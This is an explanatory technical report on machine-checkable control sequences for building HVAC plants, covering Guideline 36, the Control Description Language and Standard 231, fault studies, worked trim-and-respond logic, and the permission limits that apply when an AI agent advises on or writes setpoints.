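# Machine-Checkable Specifications of Intended Behavior for Agents Running Physical Plants

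## Plants, controllers and written control sequences

In control engineering, a plant is the physical equipment that a controller operates, such as the fans, pumps and valves that heat and cool an office building, or the reactors of a chemical works. Before a controller can run a plant, someone has to write down what it should do in each situation. Building engineers call this description a control sequence, and process engineers call it a control narrative. It is usually written in prose, which a programmer turns into controller code. A machine-checkable specification contains the same instructions in a form that a computer can execute or compare with what the controller did, so people don't have to read and argue over whether the two agree. Such a specification is needed more when an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions) runs the plant, because no engineer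 can determine its behavior by reading a program line by line.

### The air handler

Many large buildings contain an air handler, a large metal box with a fan that supplies air to rooms through ducts. Some of the air returning from the rooms leaves the building, and the rest mixes with fresh outdoor air. Dampers, sets of pivoting blades, control the proportions. The mixed air then passes over a heating coil and a cooling coil. Each coil is a bank of finned tubes carrying hot or chilled water, with a valve to regulate the flow. The air that leaves the coils is the supply air. In the common variable-air-volume design, a terminal unit near each zone (a room or group of rooms) regulates the airflow with its own damper and often reheats the air slightly.

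Sensors measure the temperature of the outdoor, return, mixed and supply air, and the pressure in the duct. The valve and damper positions show what the unit is doing. *Commissioning ASHRAE High-Performance Sequences of Operation* (Ferretti, Galler and colleagues, 2019), a technical note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists five operating states. In the first, heating, the hot water valve is open. In the second, free cooling, outdoor air is cool enough to provide all the cooling, and the damper regulates how much of it enters. In the third, used on milder days, the outdoor damper opens fully and chilled water provides the rest of the cooling. In the fourth, used when it is hot outside, the damper closes to the minimum that ventilation requires and chilled water provides nearly all the cooling. The fifth covers dehumidification and any unrecognized operation.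 Engineers call the equipment and logic for cooling with outdoor air an economizer. Economizers break so often that they appear in almost every study of building faults.

A control loop holds one measured quantity near a target, the setpoint. Say the supply air setpoint is 13 °C and the sensor reads 15 °C. The controller opens the chilled water valve somewhat, reads the sensor again, and keeps adjusting. Tuning parameters determine how strongly it reacts, and badly chosen values can make the valve swing back and forth without settling.

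Rules for changing setpoints make up much of a modern control sequence. Ferretti and colleagues describe one called trim and respond, which applies to both duct pressure and supply air temperature. While few zones are short of air, the controller lowers the pressure setpoint a little every two minutes. A terminal unit that cannot hold its zone at the zone's setpoint sends a request, or two or three if the zone is far off. Important zones may get a multiplier on their requests. When the number of requests reaches a threshold, the controller raises the pressure setpoint at a specified rate until the number falls below the threshold again. A programmer cannot implement this description without a step size, an interval, a threshold, a definition of "far off" and a list of the more important zones.

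All of this runs on a building automation system, the networked controllers and software that operate the building's equipment. Each sensor reading, command and setpoint is a named point. Other software can read points and, with permission, write to them, typically over BACnet, a standard communication protocol. The NIST team's commissioning tool, HVAC-Cx, reads points to monitor normal operation and writes to them to force a unit into a state that the weather might not produce for months. One of its test scripts sets the supply air temperature 8.3 °C below its setpoint while the heating valve is fully open, which should trigger a fault alarm.

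### From the designer to the commissioning agent

A designer, usually a mechanical engineer, writes the control sequence. A controls contractor programs it, and a commissioning agent tests the result around the time the owner takes over the building.

The designer typically hands over an untested Word document of 20 to 50 pages, according to *Modelica Meets ASHRAE*, a September 2025 conference paper by Wetter, Chen and colleagues. Designers usually have neither the budget nor the skills to develop control logic, so they describe what they want and leave the logic to the contractor. The contractor interprets the text, often by adapting code from earlier jobs. *OpenBuildingControl* (Wetter, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contractor either tries to implement the sequence as written or uses one from a similar project that "appears to have the same control intent". Reuse makes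 economic sense because the code is already known to run, but it also carries over assumptions specific to the other building.

The commissioning agent is then supposed to catch the discrepancies, but mostly does spot checks. This is because, without an executable version of the sequence, the agent has to read a paragraph for each test, work out what the controller should do, create the conditions and watch what happens. In existing buildings, agents typically test 10 percent of the terminal units, according to *Contemporary and Alternative Existing-Building Commissioning*, an article by a commissioning manager in the trade magazine HPAC.

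Michael Wetter's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is developing a replacement for this process, which may bias its description of the old one. Ferretti and colleagues, at a different laboratory, list much the same problems: custom logic for each application, poor documentation, and systems that never get fully debugged because programming and commissioning cost too much. *Implementation of Energy Code Controls Requirements in New Commercial Buildings* (Rosenberg, Hart and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with ten experienced commissioning agents. None thought that design documents always specified the controls adequately. Six did not regard checking compliance with the energy code as implicitly part of their job. Half said that they neither reviewed the design for the controls that the code requires nor tested whether those controls worked.

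### Four places where an error can sit

Suppose that on a cold morning the air handler is drawing in a lot of outdoor air with its heating valve wide open, and the rooms are still chilly. The fault could be in any of four places.

- **The intent.** The designer decided to flush the building with outdoor air every morning and misjudged what that would do in January.
- **The written specification.** The designer meant to flush only above 10 °C outdoors, and left the condition out of the document.
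- **The program.** The condition is in the document, but the contractor pasted in code from a job in a warmer city.
- **The equipment.** Intent, document and program are all fine, and the damper is stuck. Or someone has propped it open with a two-by-four, an example that Barwig, House and colleagues, in *The National Building Controls Information Program*, give in their 2002 survey of control problems.

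These faults are indistinguishable from inside the cold room. The differences between them matter because any check compares only two things. A test that compares the program with the specification will pass a program that faithfully implements a mistaken specification. An engineer who compares temperatures in the plant with what physics predicts may well find trouble, but may not be able to tell whether to call the contractor or a mechanic.

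Control errors can also show up as hardware faults. Barwig and colleagues point out that a badly tuned control loop can wear out a damper linkage until it breaks. If the case report mentioned only the broken linkage, they had to count it as a hardware problem. The program now running may also differ from the one the contractor delivered. If an operator overrides a point for maintenance and forgets to release it, the controller then behaves in a way that no document describes.

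### How often the program is wrong

Control researchers often quote the 2002 survey by Barwig and colleagues, which drew on a review of more than 40 published studies covering more than 70 buildings and over 450 control-related problems. They classed 32 percent of the problems as software related, 29 percent as human factors and 26 percent as hardware, with 13 percent too poorly described to classify. They excluded faults in the heating and cooling equipment itself, such as chillers and pumps.

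Wetter, Chen and colleagues overstate this finding when they cite it as showing that about a third of the errors were programming errors. Incorrect or inappropriate control logic was only one subcategory of "software related" problems, which also included wrong point addresses and conversion factors, setpoints that a power cut had erased, and trouble with data logging. Barwig and colleagues thought their classification too uncertain to give percentages for the subcategories, but they ranked programming among the three most frequent, along with input devices (mostly sensors) and deliberate interference by operators. Ten practitioners at a roundtable in January 2002 ranked programming first for both frequency and wasted energy. Programming errors were therefore a leading cause of control problems in the buildings surveyed, though their exact percentage is unknown. Those buildings were in the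 literature because something was wrong with them, so the survey doesn't show what share of all buildings have a bad program.

A second figure, from a 2009 study by Effinger and colleagues, is less reliable. Wetter, Ehrlich and colleagues cite the study as having identified 481 operational issues in existing commercial buildings, with control-related corrections accounting for more than 75 percent of the energy savings that commissioning could obtain. The HPAC article draws on the same study but gives different totals, 122 projects and more than 950 implemented measures, and attributes the 75 percent to nine "key measures", including optimizing the economizer, reducing equipment running time and revising the control sequence. The study is decent evidence that the savings lie in the controls, but weak evidence about who made the mistake, since fans that run all night may be following a schedule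 that the contractor programmed exactly as the owner asked.

Rosenberg and colleagues come closest to separating errors by where they occur, because they scored each place separately. Their assessors visited 24 new offices, medical buildings, shops and schools in six western US states, as soon after completion as they could. They checked 14 control requirements in the energy code, ten for heating, ventilation and air conditioning and four for lighting. Each applicable requirement received three scores out of ten, one for the design documents, one for the capability of the installed components, and one for how they had been configured. Capability averaged 9.5 and configuration 7.6. Only half of the configurations complied fully, whereas the commissioning agents in the study had guessed 79 percent.

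The equipment was mostly fine, but the design documents scored about as badly as the configurations. Optimum start (starting the heating as late as possible while still getting the building warm by opening time), automatic outdoor air dampers and thermostat setback were among the worst on both counts. Omissions in the documents seem to have become omissions in the programs, and testing a program against its document would have missed them. For five requirements, however, the configuration scored significantly better than the design, so someone later in the process was apparently supplying what the designer had left out.

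The sample was only twenty-four buildings, and the benchmark was the energy code, which is not the same as the designer's intent. Still, Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the shortfall costs roughly 12 percent of a new building's energy bill, a large loss for buildings that had only just opened.

The most recent large count covers much more equipment but is much less specific about causes. *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the output of fault detection software, which flags abnormal operation from plant data, for 3,660 air handlers and 53,865 terminal units. On any given day, 40 percent of the air handlers and 30 percent of the terminal units had at least one reported fault. The most common fault was a supply air temperature that did not match its setpoint, which the software reported at some time on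 55 percent of air handlers. A bad control program can cause this, but so can a drifting sensor, a leaking valve, or chilled water that arrives too warm from a plant elsewhere in the building.

Crowe and colleagues found that faults in the economizer sequence and in the control sequences of terminal units were common and persistent. But these faults were reported by software, with false alarms included, in buildings whose owners had chosen to pay for that software, so the 40 percent figure is not an estimate of programming error. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate, which would count faults across a representative set of buildings and trace each one to the intent, the document, the program or the equipment.

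### Guideline 36

ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, publishes Guideline 36, a set of standard control sequences that designers can adapt instead of writing each sequence from scratch. Most of the original material came from an ASHRAE research project, RP-1455, whose researchers programmed the sequences and tested them in simulation and on real control hardware. The guideline's rules for detecting faults from operating data derive from earlier work at NIST.

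The first edition of Guideline 36 appeared in 2018 and covered air-side equipment, including air handlers that serve many zones and their terminal units. A second followed in 2021. ASHRAE Journal Newsletter's *Guideline 36-2021* (2021) made the case for it by saying that custom sequences are "often dumbed down", so the buildings save less energy. The third edition, ASHRAE's *High-Performance Sequences of Operation for HVAC Systems* (2024), incorporates 23 addenda to the second and describes functional tests for confirming that a contractor has implemented the sequences. ASHRAE (2026) approved an addendum to the 2024 edition on 27 February 2026. Because the guideline keeps changing, a claim of compliance is incomplete unless it includes the edition and the addenda.

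The guideline moves much of the responsibility for two of the four places of error, the intent and the wording, from the individual designer to a committee with more time and expertise. A contractor can program a standard sequence once, debug it properly, and reuse it. The designer still has to choose the options and fill in the numbers for each building, and the program and the equipment can still be wrong.

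Researchers disagree about whether the guideline's wording is now good enough. Ferretti and colleagues call its English unambiguous and note that logic diagrams accompany it. Wetter, Ehrlich and colleagues recommend rewriting it in the Control Description Language, in which a sequence is an executable block diagram, to remove ambiguity. The second view seems a safer basis for a test, because two competent programmers can write different code from an English sentence that is clear to an expert.

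### Three roles for an AI agent

An AI agent can enter this arrangement in three ways, which differ in what still stands between the agent and the machinery.

An agent acting as an adviser reads points and makes recommendations to an operator. It might suggest that the supply air could be a degree warmer this afternoon, and the operator decides whether to change the setpoint. The operator's judgment protects the plant, but less so if the operator has got used to accepting every recommendation.

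When an agent writes setpoints, the contractor's program still moves the valves and dampers, and any limits in the program still apply. The agent can do harm only through the setpoints it is allowed to write, and an engineer can restrict each one to a range. A value within its range can still be wrong for the conditions. Supply air at the warm end may be acceptable on a dry day but leave the building damp on a humid one. The agent and the program may also write to the same setpoint. If trim and respond is adjusting the supply air setpoint every two minutes while the agent writes to it too, neither the written sequence nor the agent's instructions describe what the air handler will do.

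An agent that directly sets valve positions, damper positions and fan speed takes the place of the control program. It must therefore do everything the control sequence required of the program, including the parts an experienced contractor would have added without being told. If the outdoor damper is open in hard frost and the heating valve is shut, the water in a coil can freeze and burst the tubes. Hard-wired safety cutouts may prevent this, but no cutout stops an agent from running the building badly in less dangerous ways.

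An agent can have different roles for different points. For example, it might advise on the chillers but set the supply air temperature itself. An operator who wants to know what an agent can do to the plant should therefore start with the list of points it may write to and the values allowed for each.

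## The Control Description Language: a sequence as an executable block diagram

The Control Description Language (CDL) represents a control sequence as a block diagram that a computer can run. Each block does a small job, such as adding two numbers or delaying a signal, and wires carry the results from one block to the next. Michael Wetter's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory conceived the language in 2018, and an ASHRAE committee has since developed it into Standard 231. Some commercial controllers already use block diagrams, but each CDL block has a published meaning that doesn't depend on any vendor, so a diagram should produce the same outputs in a simulator as on a controller.

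CDL is a small subset of Modelica, an open language for describing physical systems with equations, and includes only what block diagrams need. A designer can therefore connect a CDL sequence to a Modelica model of the air handler and the building, and simulate them together over a year of weather before anyone buys a controller.

### Blocks, connectors and parameters

The smallest unit is the elementary block. The standard prescribes the library of these blocks, which covers arithmetic, logic, timers, samplers, data type conversions and calculations about moist air, and users cannot add to it. A block receives values through input connectors and sends results through output connectors. Each connector has a type: real number, integer, Boolean (true or false) or enumeration (a choice from a fixed list). A block may also have parameters, values that stay constant while the sequence runs, such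 as the gain of a control loop or the length of a delay.

In *OpenBuildingControl*, Wetter and colleagues define an elementary block as a mapping:

(p, t, u(t), x(t)) ↦ (y(t), x′(t))

Here p stands for the parameters, t for the time, u for the inputs and x for the internal state, which is whatever the block has to store. The block uses these to compute its outputs y and a new state x′. An adder has no internal state, so its output depends only on its parameters and present inputs. A block that delays a signal by two minutes has to store the signal, so two such blocks with the same input will give different outputs for a while if they started with different stored values.

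The standard fixes this mapping and leaves the code inside the block to each vendor, largely because existing control products vary so much. Some are programmed with diagrams and others with text, and they differ in the functions they offer and in how they update their outputs. In chip design, engineers write the model first and manufacturers build hardware that conforms to it. Wetter and colleagues did not expect building control companies to rework their products that way within a decade, so they chose blocks that each company could reproduce in its own language. An outsider can also check the mapping by supplying inputs and reading outputs, without seeing the vendor's code.

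Users wire elementary blocks into composite blocks, which can themselves be parts of larger composites. The 2022 paper's example is a proportional controller that multiplies the error e by a gain k and caps the output at ymax. The paper prints the formula as y = max(k e, ymax), which is almost certainly a mistake, because a limiter needs the smaller of the two numbers. If k e is 30 percent and ymax is 80 percent, the printed formula gives 80 percent, and it can never give less. Anyone who ran the formula with a few numbers would notice this error, which is easy to miss when reading.

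Real composites are much bigger. *Modelica-json* (Wetter, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Guideline 36's controller for one terminal unit consists of 42 blocks, 38 of them elementary. The files that define the blocks run to about 7,500 lines.

A sequence in a shared library has to suit many buildings, so CDL lets the sequence's author make inputs and blocks conditional. For example, a room controller might have an optional input for a carbon dioxide sensor. If the designer specifies a room without that sensor, the input disappears, along with the logic and connections that depend on it.

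Extension blocks are for anything that can't be expressed well, or at all, with elementary blocks. An extension block can contain any Modelica construct or call a vendor's compiled, proprietary logic. Like an elementary block, it is defined by its mapping from inputs and state to outputs. An engineer can run a diagram that contains compiled code and compare its outputs with a controller's, but can't read all of the diagram's logic.

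### When each block computes

Blocks and wires alone don't determine an output. The language also has to fix when each block computes, and what a block sees while its neighbor is still working. CDL follows a scheme called synchronous data flow, which comes down to a few rules:

- A variable keeps its value until something changes it, so there is always a value to read.
- Every input takes its value from exactly one output.
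- At any given instant, computation and communication take no time.

Real hardware can't follow the last rule, which is there so that every block works with values from the same moment. Suppose a request count changes from two to three just as the pressure logic is due to act on it. In CDL, the logic uses three. A controller that runs its blocks in a fixed order may reach the pressure logic before the counter and use two until the next round.

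Inside a CDL diagram, two outputs cannot feed the same input, and a translator would reject a diagram that connected them this way. This single-source rule prevents a conflict within the diagram that can arise when an AI agent writes to a setpoint the control program is also adjusting. The rule does not cover a value that arrives from outside over the building's network, so an engineer who wants both the agent and the program to influence the setpoint has to draw the agent's value as an input and add a block that decides between them.

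Wetter and colleagues require what they call deterministic computation, meaning that any two implementations of a sequence, in controllers or simulators, must compute identical control signals. Without this requirement, a diagram might permit both 99 and 117 pascals for the same history of inputs, and an engineer who found 117 on the controller and 99 in the simulation would not know whether anything was wrong. Tests still allow a tolerance because controllers round numbers and keep time slightly differently, but the tolerance should not have to cover different interpretations of the logic.

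Many existing products do not follow these rules. Wetter and colleagues (2025) describe the committee's discussions of the differences. For example, Modelica treats integers and real numbers as separate types, while many building automation systems store integers as real numbers. Many also lack a mechanism for coordinating events that occur at the same time.

### Trim and respond in numbers

Trim and respond, the rule that lowers a setpoint until enough zones send requests to raise it, is small enough to work through by hand. An older way to control duct pressure is to find the terminal unit whose damper is furthest open and adjust the pressure until that damper reaches a target position. The target has to be short of fully open, because the loop raises the pressure only when the damper opens past it. Trim and respond has no such constraint, so the dampers can stay closer to fully open and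 the fan can run at a lower pressure.

Guideline 36 supplies default values for an air handler that serves many zones, which designers can change for a particular building. In the 2018 edition, the pressure setpoint starts at 120 pascals and stays there for ten minutes after the fan starts. Then, every two minutes, the controller trims 12 pascals from it. The controller ignores the first two requests for more pressure and adds 15 pascals for each additional request, up to 32 pascals in one step. The setpoint may not fall below 25 pascals or rise above a maximum that depends on the ductwork, here taken as 400.

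If s is the setpoint and R the number of requests, each step computes

response = min(32, 15 × max(0, R − 2))

new s = s − 12 + response, kept between 25 and 400

The table follows an invented morning on which a few rooms warm up quickly.

| Minutes after fan start | Requests | Trim (Pa) | Response (Pa) | New setpoint (Pa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −12 | 0 | 108 |
| 12 | 2 | −12 | 0 | 96 |
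| 14 | 3 | −12 | +15 | 99 |
| 16 | 4 | −12 | +30 | 117 |
| 18 | 6 | −12 | +32 | 137 |
| 20 | 1 | −12 | 0 | 125 |

At minute 12, two zones request air, but the pressure still falls. At minute 14, a third request nearly cancels the trim. At minute 18, six requests would add 60 pascals, but the cap limits the response to 32.

The same logic as a simplified block diagram looks like this:

1. A sampler reads the request count every 120 seconds and holds it in between.
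2. One block subtracts 2 from the count, and another replaces a negative result with zero.
3. A conversion block turns the integer into a real number, because the next block, which multiplies by 15, accepts only real numbers.
4. A minimum block passes on either that product or the constant 32, whichever is smaller.
5. Two adders combine the response, the constant −12 and the previous setpoint.
6. A minimum and a maximum block keep the sum between 25 and 400.
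7. A timer turns true once the fan has run for ten minutes. It operates a switch, which outputs 120 until then and the computed value afterwards.
8. A delay block stores the switch's output for one two-minute step and returns it to the adders as the previous setpoint.

The delay block makes each setpoint depend on the previous one. Because computation takes no time, a wire straight from the output back to the adders would make the setpoint depend on itself at the same instant, and no value could satisfy that.

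Drawing the diagram requires choices that the written description leaves open. "Up to 32 pascals in one step" could limit the response alone or the whole change, including the trim. The second reading would put the setpoint at 149 pascals at minute 18 instead of 137. In the diagram, the minimum block comes before the adders, so the limit applies only to the response. Waiting ten minutes and then acting "every two minutes" could put the first trim at minute 10 or minute 12. With the wiring above, it comes at minute 10.

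The example also shows why internal state matters in a comparison. Suppose two controllers run this same program and receive the same requests, but one starts from 120 pascals and the other from 140. The second will stay 20 pascals higher in every row of the table. The gap closes only when a setpoint reaches one of its limits or the fan restarts. Wetter and colleagues note that many building automation systems provide no way to set or record initial states. They recommend starting a comparison after the initial differences have died away, which can take a long time for trim and respond.

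### Running the whole sequence against a building

Trim and respond is one of many reusable parts in the Modelica Buildings Library, the open collection in which the Berkeley group publishes its models. Wetter and colleagues compared the complete Guideline 36 sequence with an older published ASHRAE sequence on a model of one five-zone office floor, using the weather of a typical Chicago year. The floor used 14 percent less energy for heating, cooling and fans under the Guideline 36 sequence. Its control logic took six to seven times as much code as the older sequence, and more code than the model of the heating and cooling equipment.

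The group had previously published a saving of 30 percent for the same comparison. Most of the drop came from correcting the older sequence's minimum outdoor air flow, which had been more than twice what it should have been. The group also corrected a loop in the Guideline 36 sequence whose integral time was 1,200 seconds. Integral time determines how quickly a loop corrects a persistent error, and with this setting the loop barely did so. The diagram was valid CDL and ran without trouble despite the bad value. Whoever writes an executable sequence still has to test it and look at the curves.

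The simulations also exposed problems in the guideline itself that a committee of experts had missed in review. In some conditions, the mixed air fell below freezing. In others, a control signal chattered, switching on and off rapidly, because a single threshold flips the signal every time a value crosses it. The usual fix, which real controllers also need, is hysteresis (separate thresholds for switching on and off) or a timer. ASHRAE improved Guideline 36 in response to both findings.

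### From the diagram to a commercial controller

Few building controllers can run Modelica or accept compiled code, so someone has to translate a CDL sequence into the controller's own language. The Berkeley group's translator, modelica-json, does the first half of this work. It parses the Modelica files, checks that they stay within the CDL subset, and writes the sequence out as JSON, a plain text format that almost any programming language can read. This expands the terminal unit controller from 260,000 characters to about 2.2 million. Wetter and colleagues accept the larger size because Modelica, though easier for people to read, is harder for programs to parse.

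The same tool can produce a web page or Word document from the diagram, with tables of parameters and a list of points for contractors to price. This reverses the usual order, in which a contractor writes a program from a Word document. If the designer changes the diagram and exports it again, the new document includes the changes.

The standard has since adopted a more structured version, the Control eXchange Format (CXF). A CXF file is a graph of blocks, connectors and parameters that records relations such as which block contains which and which output feeds which input. It omits the code inside elementary blocks because the receiving product has its own. It also has no conditional parts. A room controller in a CDL library can have an optional carbon dioxide sensor, but the exported CXF file either includes the sensor or leaves it out. The recipient can therefore see what the designer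 chose for this building, but not the alternatives. The designer can also export annotations that describe what an input means in the building, in a separate file.

For the second half of the work, the group collaborated with Automated Logic, a Carrier-owned company whose WebCTRL product uses a block language called EIKON. Their prototype translated Guideline 36's sequence for a multi-zone air handler and its terminal units from the earlier JSON form into EIKON. A set of rules specified which EIKON block to use for each CDL block and how to convert its parameters. The translator handled composite blocks by recursively expanding them into elementary blocks.

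Some of those have an exact EIKON counterpart, such as the block that outputs true when either input is true. CDL's adder, however, computes y = k1 u1 + k2 u2, with a separate gain for each input, whereas EIKON's computes y = u1 + u2. If both gains are 1, the translator uses the EIKON adder. Otherwise it writes a few lines in WebCTRL's text language, Operators' Control Language, and wraps them as a custom block. An expression that passes a parameter down through several levels may also have no equivalent, so the translator then calculates the value and enters the number.

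The last step redraws the diagram. CDL allows two wires to lie on top of each other and EIKON doesn't, so the program has to reroute some of them. The company keeps this part of the code proprietary because it relies on internal knowledge of the product.

The finished EIKON program contains no reference to CDL, so technicians can maintain it with the tools they already have. This is a large practical advantage, but if a technician later edits the program, the specification will not change unless someone also updates it or exports the edited logic back.

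Wetter and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they believed this was the first translation of a Modelica sequence into a commercial control platform's own language. The prototype is good evidence that translation is feasible, but weaker evidence that the translated program behaves like the original, because the conformance test in the same paper used a different sequence, for a unit that serves a single zone. A translator can contain mistakes that are easy to miss. If it omitted the adder's gains, for example, it would still produce a tidy diagram that ran.

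### What it cost to leave out state machines

A state machine is a program that is always in exactly one of several named states and moves between them under stated conditions. It is a natural way to describe much of what a plant does. For example, a chiller is off, starting, running or shutting down, and an engineer can list the few events that change its state. Modern simulation tools generally support state machines, but CDL's core language does not, because control companies told Wetter and colleagues that their products couldn't support them.

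The group applied the same test to other features and dropped several, including Modelica's explicit clocks. It also decided against starting from IEC 61131-3, the international standard for programming industrial controllers, which does have state machines. Building control products are often too limited to support what that standard allows.

Elementary blocks proved hard to use for central plants, where a controller brings several chillers, boilers or heat pumps on and off in stages. With only these blocks, an author has to imitate a state machine using Boolean signals and stored values, and make sure that no combination of simultaneous events puts the plant in a wrong state even for an instant. When the Berkeley group merged two sentences of a staging rule into one condition, the simulated plant passed through an unavailable stage in zero time and triggered that stage's whole start-up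 procedure. Fixing this with elementary blocks took several attempts. Wetter and colleagues report that finite state machines made the job much simpler and the diagram easier to read.

They used an extension block to hold the state machine. This solves the problem for the author but leaves part of it to the vendor. On export, Standard 231 requires every extension block to become a Functional Mock-up Unit, a sealed package that runs on any software supporting a certain interface. Most building automation systems do not support that interface. A vendor can instead reproduce the block in its own language, but then a programmer is back to writing plant logic by hand, with the package as a reference for testing.

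The decision to keep the language small still looks right, because a richer language that no installed product could accept would have remained a research tool. The smaller one has been enough for air handlers and terminal units, which make up most of the controllers in an office building. But automatic translation is weakest for plants with many large machines that can be unavailable in many ways, where the logic is also hardest to get right.

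The language has also gained inheritance, which lets one block take over another's definition and add to it. It had none in 2022, but by 2025 a block could inherit from one other block.

### Standard 231 and the products that can read it

ASHRAE accepted the proposal for a standard in 2020, and the committee first met that September. The committee eventually had 30 members, including manufacturers, designers and researchers. The first public review ran from 2 February to 18 March 2024 (ASHRAE, 2024), and the second from 20 June to 4 August 2025 (ASHRAE, *Standards Actions*, 2025). During this time the document was numbered 231P, with the P marking it as a proposal.

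ASHRAE 231P was still unpublished on 23 October 2025. Minutes from that day (ASHRAE, 2025) record a motion to place it on continuous maintenance "upon publication" and to form a standing committee for it. Wetter and colleagues had written in September that it might be published in early 2026.

Later descriptions differ on whether the standard has been published. An undated ASHRAE page of resource files calls it "ANSI/ASHRAE Standard 231", without the P, and says the standing committee is being formed. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Overview about Control Description Language and ASHRAE Standard 231P*, also undated, still calls the standard proposed. ASHRAE is the publisher, and its page fits the request in the October motion, so the standard has most likely been published since then and the laboratory's page is out of date. The exact publication date is uncertain. A contract that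 requires CDL should cite a specific edition, because drafts and unofficial specifications have circulated for years.

According to ASHRAE's page, commercially available programming tools "shall be able to import and export logic" in CDL or CXF. The standard is voluntary, so this requirement binds only vendors that claim to comply or whose customers insist on it. Most vendors prefer CXF, which spares them from writing a Modelica parser, although Wetter and colleagues found one company that had started writing one.

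In September 2025 nobody had a finished product. Automated Logic was still developing its WebCTRL translator. Tridium, another maker of building automation systems, had recently begun work on a parser and translator, as had SkyFoundry and Normal, which sell software for managing energy data. KTC, a controls company, was working with the Berkeley group to translate CDL into the IEC standard's file format for use on industrial controllers. In 2022 the group had thought this feasible but had not tried it. Meta was using CDL and the Modelica library to design and operate data centers. All the major US vendors had voting members on the committee, which suggests interest but doesn't commit any of them to a release date. A building owner who wants to import a CDL sequence should ask the vendor to demonstrate the import with that sequence, including any extension blocks.

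## Translating prose into control logic: how people and language models misread it

Someone still has to write the executable sequence that a controller imports, usually by translating prose. The Berkeley group that created CDL has done a lot of this translation by hand. Its members know the equipment and can run every draft in a simulator, so their mistakes are a fair indication of how hard the job is. They have described two of these mistakes in detail.

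### Two passages that experts got wrong

An older ASHRAE collection of standard sequences requires an air handler's heating valve, dampers and cooling valve to "modulate in sequence to maintain the supply air temperature set point". Wetter and colleagues first built this as three control loops, one for each device, with three different setpoints. The devices operate in sequence only if the setpoints are staggered. For example, the setpoints might be 12 °C for heating, 13 °C for the dampers and 14 °C for cooling (invented numbers). If an operator changes the heating setpoint to 15 °C, supply air at 14.5 °C is below the heating setpoint but above the cooling setpoint. Both valves then open, and the unit wastes energy by heating and cooling the same air.

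The group later rebuilt the logic as one loop with one setpoint. As the loop's output rises from 0 to 100 percent, the heating valve closes, then the outdoor damper opens, then the cooling valve opens, each over a separate part of the range (a third each, for example). No output value opens both valves, so a badly chosen setpoint can still make the air too warm or too cold, but it can't make the system heat and cool the air at the same time.

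The three-loop version may not have been a misreading. The sentence mentions a single setpoint, which favors a single loop. But it doesn't mention loops, and anyone testing the first program with sensible setpoints would have seen the devices open one after another, as the text requires.

The other mistake, the merged staging rule that sent a simulated central plant through an unavailable stage, came from misreading the word "when". The written rule said that the controller skips any unavailable stage while it is changing stages, and that when the current stage becomes unavailable, it moves to the next higher available one. Wetter and colleagues merged these two parts into "if a stage is unavailable, move to the next stage". The merged rule sounds equivalent, but it replaces "when", which refers to the moment something changes, with "if", which refers to a condition that can stay true for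 hours.

Suppose the plant is in stage 1, stage 2 is out for maintenance, and the building needs more cooling. Under the written rule, the controller goes straight to stage 3. Under the merged rule, it does this:

1. The command to stage up moves the plant from stage 1 to stage 2.
2. Stage 2 is unavailable, so the condition is true and the plant moves to stage 3.

Both steps happen at the same instant, so a graph of the stage against time jumps directly from 1 to 3. A simple test passes even though the controller enabled stage 2 in between.

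### How the corrections changed an energy estimate

The "in sequence" correction was part of the revision that cut Guideline 36's estimated energy saving from 30 to 14 percent.

The comparison with the older sequence changed only the control program. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Example Application* describes the simulated office floor as having four zones around the perimeter and one in the core, with walls and windows that meet a 2004 energy standard. Apart from the control of duct pressure, the two programs differed in four main ways:

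- **Supply air temperature.** The older sequence holds it constant while the building is occupied. Guideline 36 adjusts it according to the outdoor temperature and requests from the zones.
- **Dampers.** The older sequence opens the outdoor air damper and closes the return air damper together. Guideline 36 first opens the outdoor damper and then closes the return damper, which lowers the pressure the fan has to produce.
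- **Minimum outdoor air.** The older sequence uses a fixed amount, whereas Guideline 36 recalculates it as conditions change.
- **Heating in the zones.** In the older sequence, a terminal unit supplies a constant airflow when its zone needs heat. In Guideline 36, the airflow varies with the need.

Wetter and colleagues converted the coils' heating and cooling into electricity use, assuming that one unit of electricity provides 4 units of heating or 3.2 of cooling. The table gives the results in kilowatt-hours per square meter per year.

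| | Heating | Cooling | Fans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older sequence | 5.1 | 16.1 | 2.4 | 23.5 |
| Guideline 36 | 3.7 | 14.7 | 1.8 | 20.2 |
| Reduction | 27% | 9% | 25% | 14% |

The system moved less air overall under Guideline 36 and took in a smaller share of outdoor air. The older sequence often supplied air colder than the zones needed, so the terminal units had to reheat it.

Wetter and colleagues attribute the fall from 30 to 14 percent to three main changes, which they list in order of importance:

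1. **Minimum outdoor air.** This covers both corrections already described, to the older sequence's oversized setpoint and to the badly tuned airflow loop in the Guideline 36 model.
2. **Room temperature.** They gave the older sequence's terminal units a separate airflow setpoint for heating. The ASHRAE publication doesn't specify this logic, so the group had to supply its own.
3. **Supply air temperature.** They replaced the three control loops with one.

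The correction to the ambiguous "in sequence" sentence came last. The largest change corrected a wrongly sized setpoint rather than a misread control sequence, and the room temperature change supplied something the text had omitted. Wetter and colleagues give no separate figure for each change, so the effect of the "in sequence" correction is unknown, and the doubling of the estimated savings cannot be attributed to ambiguous prose.

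All these changes were to the older sequence, except for the tuning of the airflow loop. The older sequence's faults had made Guideline 36 look better than it was. The group found these faults while trying to explain why the savings were so large.

### Errors that appeared only with the building attached

Wetter and colleagues tested every control block in open loop before running the full simulation. In an open-loop test, an engineer feeds prepared inputs to a block and checks the outputs. In a closed-loop simulation, the outputs operate a simulated building, whose temperatures and airflows become the controller's next inputs. They report that various programming errors, misinterpretations and ambiguities in Guideline 36 became apparent only in closed loop.

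An open-loop test covers only situations that its author thought of. A programmer who misunderstood a sentence while writing the block can also easily misunderstand it again when deciding what the block should output, so the test may miss the error. A closed-loop simulation doesn't need an expected value for every signal. It can reveal the error through its effect on the plant, such as a zone that stays cold all morning, even if the programmer misread the text.

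The group also had nothing reliable to compare its translation with. Nobody can execute the English text. Automated Logic had a program "close to" the current version of the guideline, but the company's simulator had no easy way to accept outside test data. Closed-loop simulation filled much of this gap with a modest amount of computing time. Simulating a year under Guideline 36 took just under two hours, about twice as long as under the older sequence.

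### Spec2Control: from control narratives to diagrams

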